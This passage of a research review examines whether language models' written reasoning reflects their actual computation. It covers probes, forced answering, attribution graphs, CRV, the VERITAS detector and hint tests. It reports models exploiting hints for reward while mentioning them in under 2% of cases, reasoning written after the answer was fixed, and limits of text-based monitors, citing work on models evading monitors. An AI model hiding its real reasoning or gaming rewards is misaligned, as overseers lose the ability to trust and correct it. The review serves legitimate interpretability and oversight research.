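In one of their examples, a model working on a competition geometry problem produces two almost identical steps. In one, it writes that it may have set up the problem incorrectly, and in the other, that it may have put point A in the wrong place. The general doubt made no difference, but the doubt about point A revealed a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

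Only 1.8% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote in the main test, with its thinking mode off, were consequential. Language models were poor at finding these steps just by reading the reasoning. Du and colleagues then trained critics, models that predict these measurements from the text. The table shows how many of the steps that the critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. The ceiling is the score from using half of the reruns to predict the result of the other half.

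| Final answer | Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | just over 60% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

The critics could find the consequential steps in failed solutions but missed most of them in successful ones. Part of the difference may be that the consequential step in a failed solution is often the one where the model states its answer, which a critic can recognise without understanding the argument. Larger critics did little better than small ones, which suggests that the text contains limited information about which steps mattered.

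A model may use a step even when the step's advantage is low. In the pens problem, almost any capable model would write 12 × 3 = 36 next, so seeing that step hardly changes the chance of reaching 30. The model may still need the 36 to do the subtraction. Du and colleagues make the same point about steps in logical expressions, which can be necessary even though their advantage is zero. The measure is most useful on problems that are difficult for the model, where its next step is less certain.

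They also combined the measure with a hint. Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 real-life disputes in which most people thought the author was in the wrong, and the hint suggested that the author was not. Without the hint, 37% of the answers matched that suggestion, and 58% of the traces contained at least one consequential step. With the hint, the figures were 95% and 15%. In most cases the hint had determined the answer before the model wrote anything, so even a step that mentioned the hint had no effect on it. A hint test would count such a trace as faithful because it mentions the hint, although the rest of its reasoning made no measurable difference.

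### Settling on an answer before the reasoning ends

A model may also settle on an answer early when nobody has planted a hint. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how soon this happens in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using three methods at many points in each trace:

- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, predicted the model's final answer.
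- In forced answering, the researchers cut the reasoning short and had the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it indicated, if any.

If the probe or the forced answer is right long before the monitor can identify an answer, the text doesn't yet show the answer the model is already likely to give. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

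On MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, the probe and forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three began with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues calculated the average difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. A value near zero means they improved at about the same rate.

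| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS-120B, which showed a considerable gap even on the harder questions. Part of the MMLU gap at the very start comes from how the comparison was designed, because the monitor's instructions allow it to give no answer until the text indicates one.

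In one MMLU question, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. Another question asked what a piece of code prints in Python 3. The probe at first predicted an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and the written answer and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

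The probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces. In these traces, the model reconsidered, backtracked or reported a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the others. Such steps are therefore some evidence of real uncertainty. Their timing is less informative, because whether they came before or after a change in the probe's prediction varied with the model, the dataset and the length of the window examined.

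A probe can find information that the network contains but doesn't use, so its success alone doesn't prove that the model's answer was already fixed. Forced answering is stronger evidence because the model itself produces the answer. Boppana and colleagues also tested stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% and using the probe's answer. On MMLU, this kept 97% of the original accuracy with 68% fewer tokens, so the remaining reasoning added little accuracy.

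Reasoning written after a model has already decided on its answer can still be useful, for example if it checks the answer and would have exposed a mistake. If the answer to the pens problem came from memory, a correct calculation written afterwards would still prove that the answer is 30. It would mislead only readers who want to know where the answer came from.

### How an attribution graph traces a computation

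A probe can show that the network already contains the answer without showing how it got there. Attribution graphs are an attempt to trace the computation itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to a language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They look like reasoning graphs, but they record something else:

| | Graph of written steps | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
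| Node | A statement in the reasoning | An input token, an active internal feature or a possible next token |
| Arrow | One statement is a premise of another | One component influenced another |
| Source of the arrows | The model's own report or another reader's interpretation | A calculation from the network's activity |
| Question it can answer | Does the conclusion follow? | What contributed to this output? |

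*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhao of the debate experiments) describes how to build one. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer contains a block of computation that is hard to interpret because its individual numbers have no obvious meaning. The researchers train a substitute for each block, called a transcoder, which approximates the block's output using a small number of active features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as multiplication.

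They then replace the original blocks with the transcoders and run the model. An algorithm starts from the scores for the next token and works backwards to the features that influenced those scores most, then to the features that influenced them, and so on to the input tokens. Removing the weaker connections leaves a graph of the main influences.

For the pens problem with an answer key, strong paths from "36" and "6" to the output "30" would suggest subtraction, and a strong path from the answer key would suggest copying. The graph could show both. It also describes the modified model, so how accurately it describes the original depends on how well the transcoders approximate the blocks they replace.

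### Using attribution graphs to find wrong steps

Zhao and colleagues built such a graph for every reasoning step that Llama 3.1-8B wrote in three kinds of problem. They measured properties of each graph, such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and the density of connections. In their method, called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), a classifier used these measurements to predict whether the step was wrong.

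The table gives the probability, in percent, that a method rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing scores 50. The last column shows the trade-off in catching nearly all errors with CRV.

| Problems | Best other method | CRV | CRV trained on one of the other sets | Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 58.8 | 75.9 | 45.8–61.6 | 79% |
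| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 55.1–69.6 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 62.6 | 70.2 | 44.4–57.0 | 80% |

CRV beat every other method in the comparison, which suggests that wrong steps leave traces in the network's activity. But those traces differ from task to task, since a classifier trained on one kind of problem often did little better than guessing on another. Zhao and colleagues say that CRV needs too much computation to serve as a verifier. Its false alarms also make it impractical for that use, and a calculator would check the arithmetic steps exactly.

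The shape of the graph contributed less than its contents did. On arithmetic, removing the measurements of connections and paths lowered the score from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the measurements of individual features lowered it to 88.3.

CRV's main advantage over a calculator is that it can help explain an error. In one case, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It got 14 for 5 + 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. CRV flagged this step, and the researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, the right answer. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These interventions are better evidence of a cause than the classifier's scores, but they cover only two cases.

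None of these results measure faithfulness, because the classifier was trained on labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect. A program labeled the steps in the two artificial tasks. For GSM8K, Llama 3.3-70B labeled them, and the researchers reviewed many of its labels by hand. If a model recalled 30 and then wrote a correct graph for the pens problem, every step would still be labeled "correct".

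### A detector that uses hidden states

Wang, He and colleagues (2026; not the Wang who worked on locating errors) describe VERITAS, a detector designed to detect faithfulness directly, in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. It uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network passes from one layer to the next as it processes each token.

To interpret a hidden state h at layer ℓ, VERITAS estimates which words it makes the model more likely to produce. A matrix J_ℓ describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer on average. The model's usual output matrix W then turns the result into probabilities for words:

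softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

VERITAS next compares traces labeled faithful with traces labeled unfaithful for the same question. It divides each trace into five parts and, at every layer, subtracts the average hidden state of the unfaithful traces from that of the faithful ones. It keeps the words that best match this difference, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new trace, it measures how strongly the hidden states match those words, in which layers and parts they match, and how the match changes along the way. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the trace faithful or unfaithful.

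The results below are for the version that uses Qwen3-4B. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faithful traces and the share of unfaithful traces that a detector identifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

| Dataset | Traces | Source of the labels | Language model as judge | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 1,016 | Whether the trace mentions a hint | 58.1 | 85.2 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 354 | Expert annotators | 67.3 | 76.5 |
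| LogiQA (logic) | 400 | Expert annotators | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 389 | Expert annotators | 57.1 | 76.8 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 161 | Expert annotators | 44.4 | 64.1 |

VERITAS was clearly better than the judges, but the judges were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and reasoning switched off. A stronger judge might close much of the gap.

### What the faithfulness labels measure

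The labels limit what VERITAS can prove. In BonaFide, every trace ends with the answer that a misleading hint suggested. A trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and unfaithful otherwise. The detector therefore learned to recognise whether the text contains that acknowledgement. It also has the same weakness as hint tests, since a trace that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the reasoning accurately.

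The other four datasets use verdicts from experts, who agreed closely with each other. Their agreement shows that they applied similar standards, but it doesn't show that they knew how the models produced the answers. The internal states of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the four models that wrote these traces, are not public, so the experts had to judge those traces without seeing the models' internal computation.

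The hidden states also come mostly from models that did not write the traces. Ten models wrote the BonaFide traces, but Wang and colleagues fed the finished traces to Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1-8B and recorded that model's hidden states as it processed the text. When GPT-4o mini wrote a trace and Qwen3-4B processed it, the detector measured how Qwen3-4B responded to the text, which is not direct evidence about the computation inside GPT-4o mini.

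The results fit this interpretation. VERITAS averaged 74.9% with Qwen3-4B and 73.7% with Llama 3.1-8B, although most of the traces came from neither model. This would be expected if the signal came from the text of the traces, but surprising if it depended on the computation that produced them. VERITAS may still be useful for finding traces that experts would consider suspicious.

A better test would examine the model that wrote the trace and use labels that don't depend on the text. For example, researchers could change an internal feature that corresponds to a written reason and see whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues (2026), who instead compare a graph of a model's internal computation with a graph built from its written steps. This comparison addresses the right question, but a mismatch could also come from a mistake in either graph.

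### What developers have reported

Researchers at AI companies have both warned against relying on written reasoning and given it qualified support. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning. According to Young, these models mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI argued that written reasoning can be highly informative for monitoring even when it isn't fully faithful.

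These conclusions are compatible. A monitor can detect cheating without a complete account of the computation, but only if some sign of the cheating appears in the text. Both papers date from 2025, and the rates they report may not hold for later models, since Young found large differences even between models from the same developer.

### Three views of chain-of-thought

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The evidence that it isn't sufficient is strong. Even the best model in Young's test failed to mention about one in ten of the hints that influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 went through the options for "New World Order" when its answer was already predictable. There is less evidence that it isn't necessary. Researchers used CRV to trace an arithmetic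 error to an internal feature, but only in a short calculation by a small model.

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. In the Python question, the text and the probe's output changed together, so someone reading the text would have learned roughly when the model corrected itself. Without a probe, however, it is hard to know which traces are like that one.

Du and colleagues summarise *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) as finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Consistent with this, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal activity progressed together on GPQA Diamond but not on MMLU. Smaller versions of the model, for which MMLU is harder, also showed a smaller gap between the probe and the monitor. In Du and colleagues' tests, traces on harder mathematics problems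 were more likely to contain a consequential step.

GPT-OSS-120B fits less well, since its gap on GPQA Diamond remained substantial. Difficulty is also a poor guide when the prompt offers a shortcut, because a model given an answer key no longer needs its reasoning, even for a graduate-level question. The low acknowledgment rates in hint tests therefore narrow Emmons and colleagues' claim but don't contradict it. To apply it, a reader has to know that the model needed the steps, which may not be clear from the text alone.

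Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) take a third view in *State over Tokens*. They treat written reasoning as an "externalized computational state", a kind of working memory that the model uses for later steps, rather than as a message to a reader. This view has a theoretical basis. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof that, in an idealised setting, a language model that can write t intermediate tokens can carry out any computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer. The proof doesn't require the tokens to make sense to a person.

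This view explains why a step can matter without looking important, as Du and colleagues found in correct solutions. It also allows for cases where the text's ordinary meaning matters. When Somov and colleagues changed an item in a grading checklist, the model's score often changed as the rubric required, so the model had used the item much as a person would. But on MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote long passages after its answer was predictable and could stop early with little loss of accuracy, so the answer did not need those passages as working memory.
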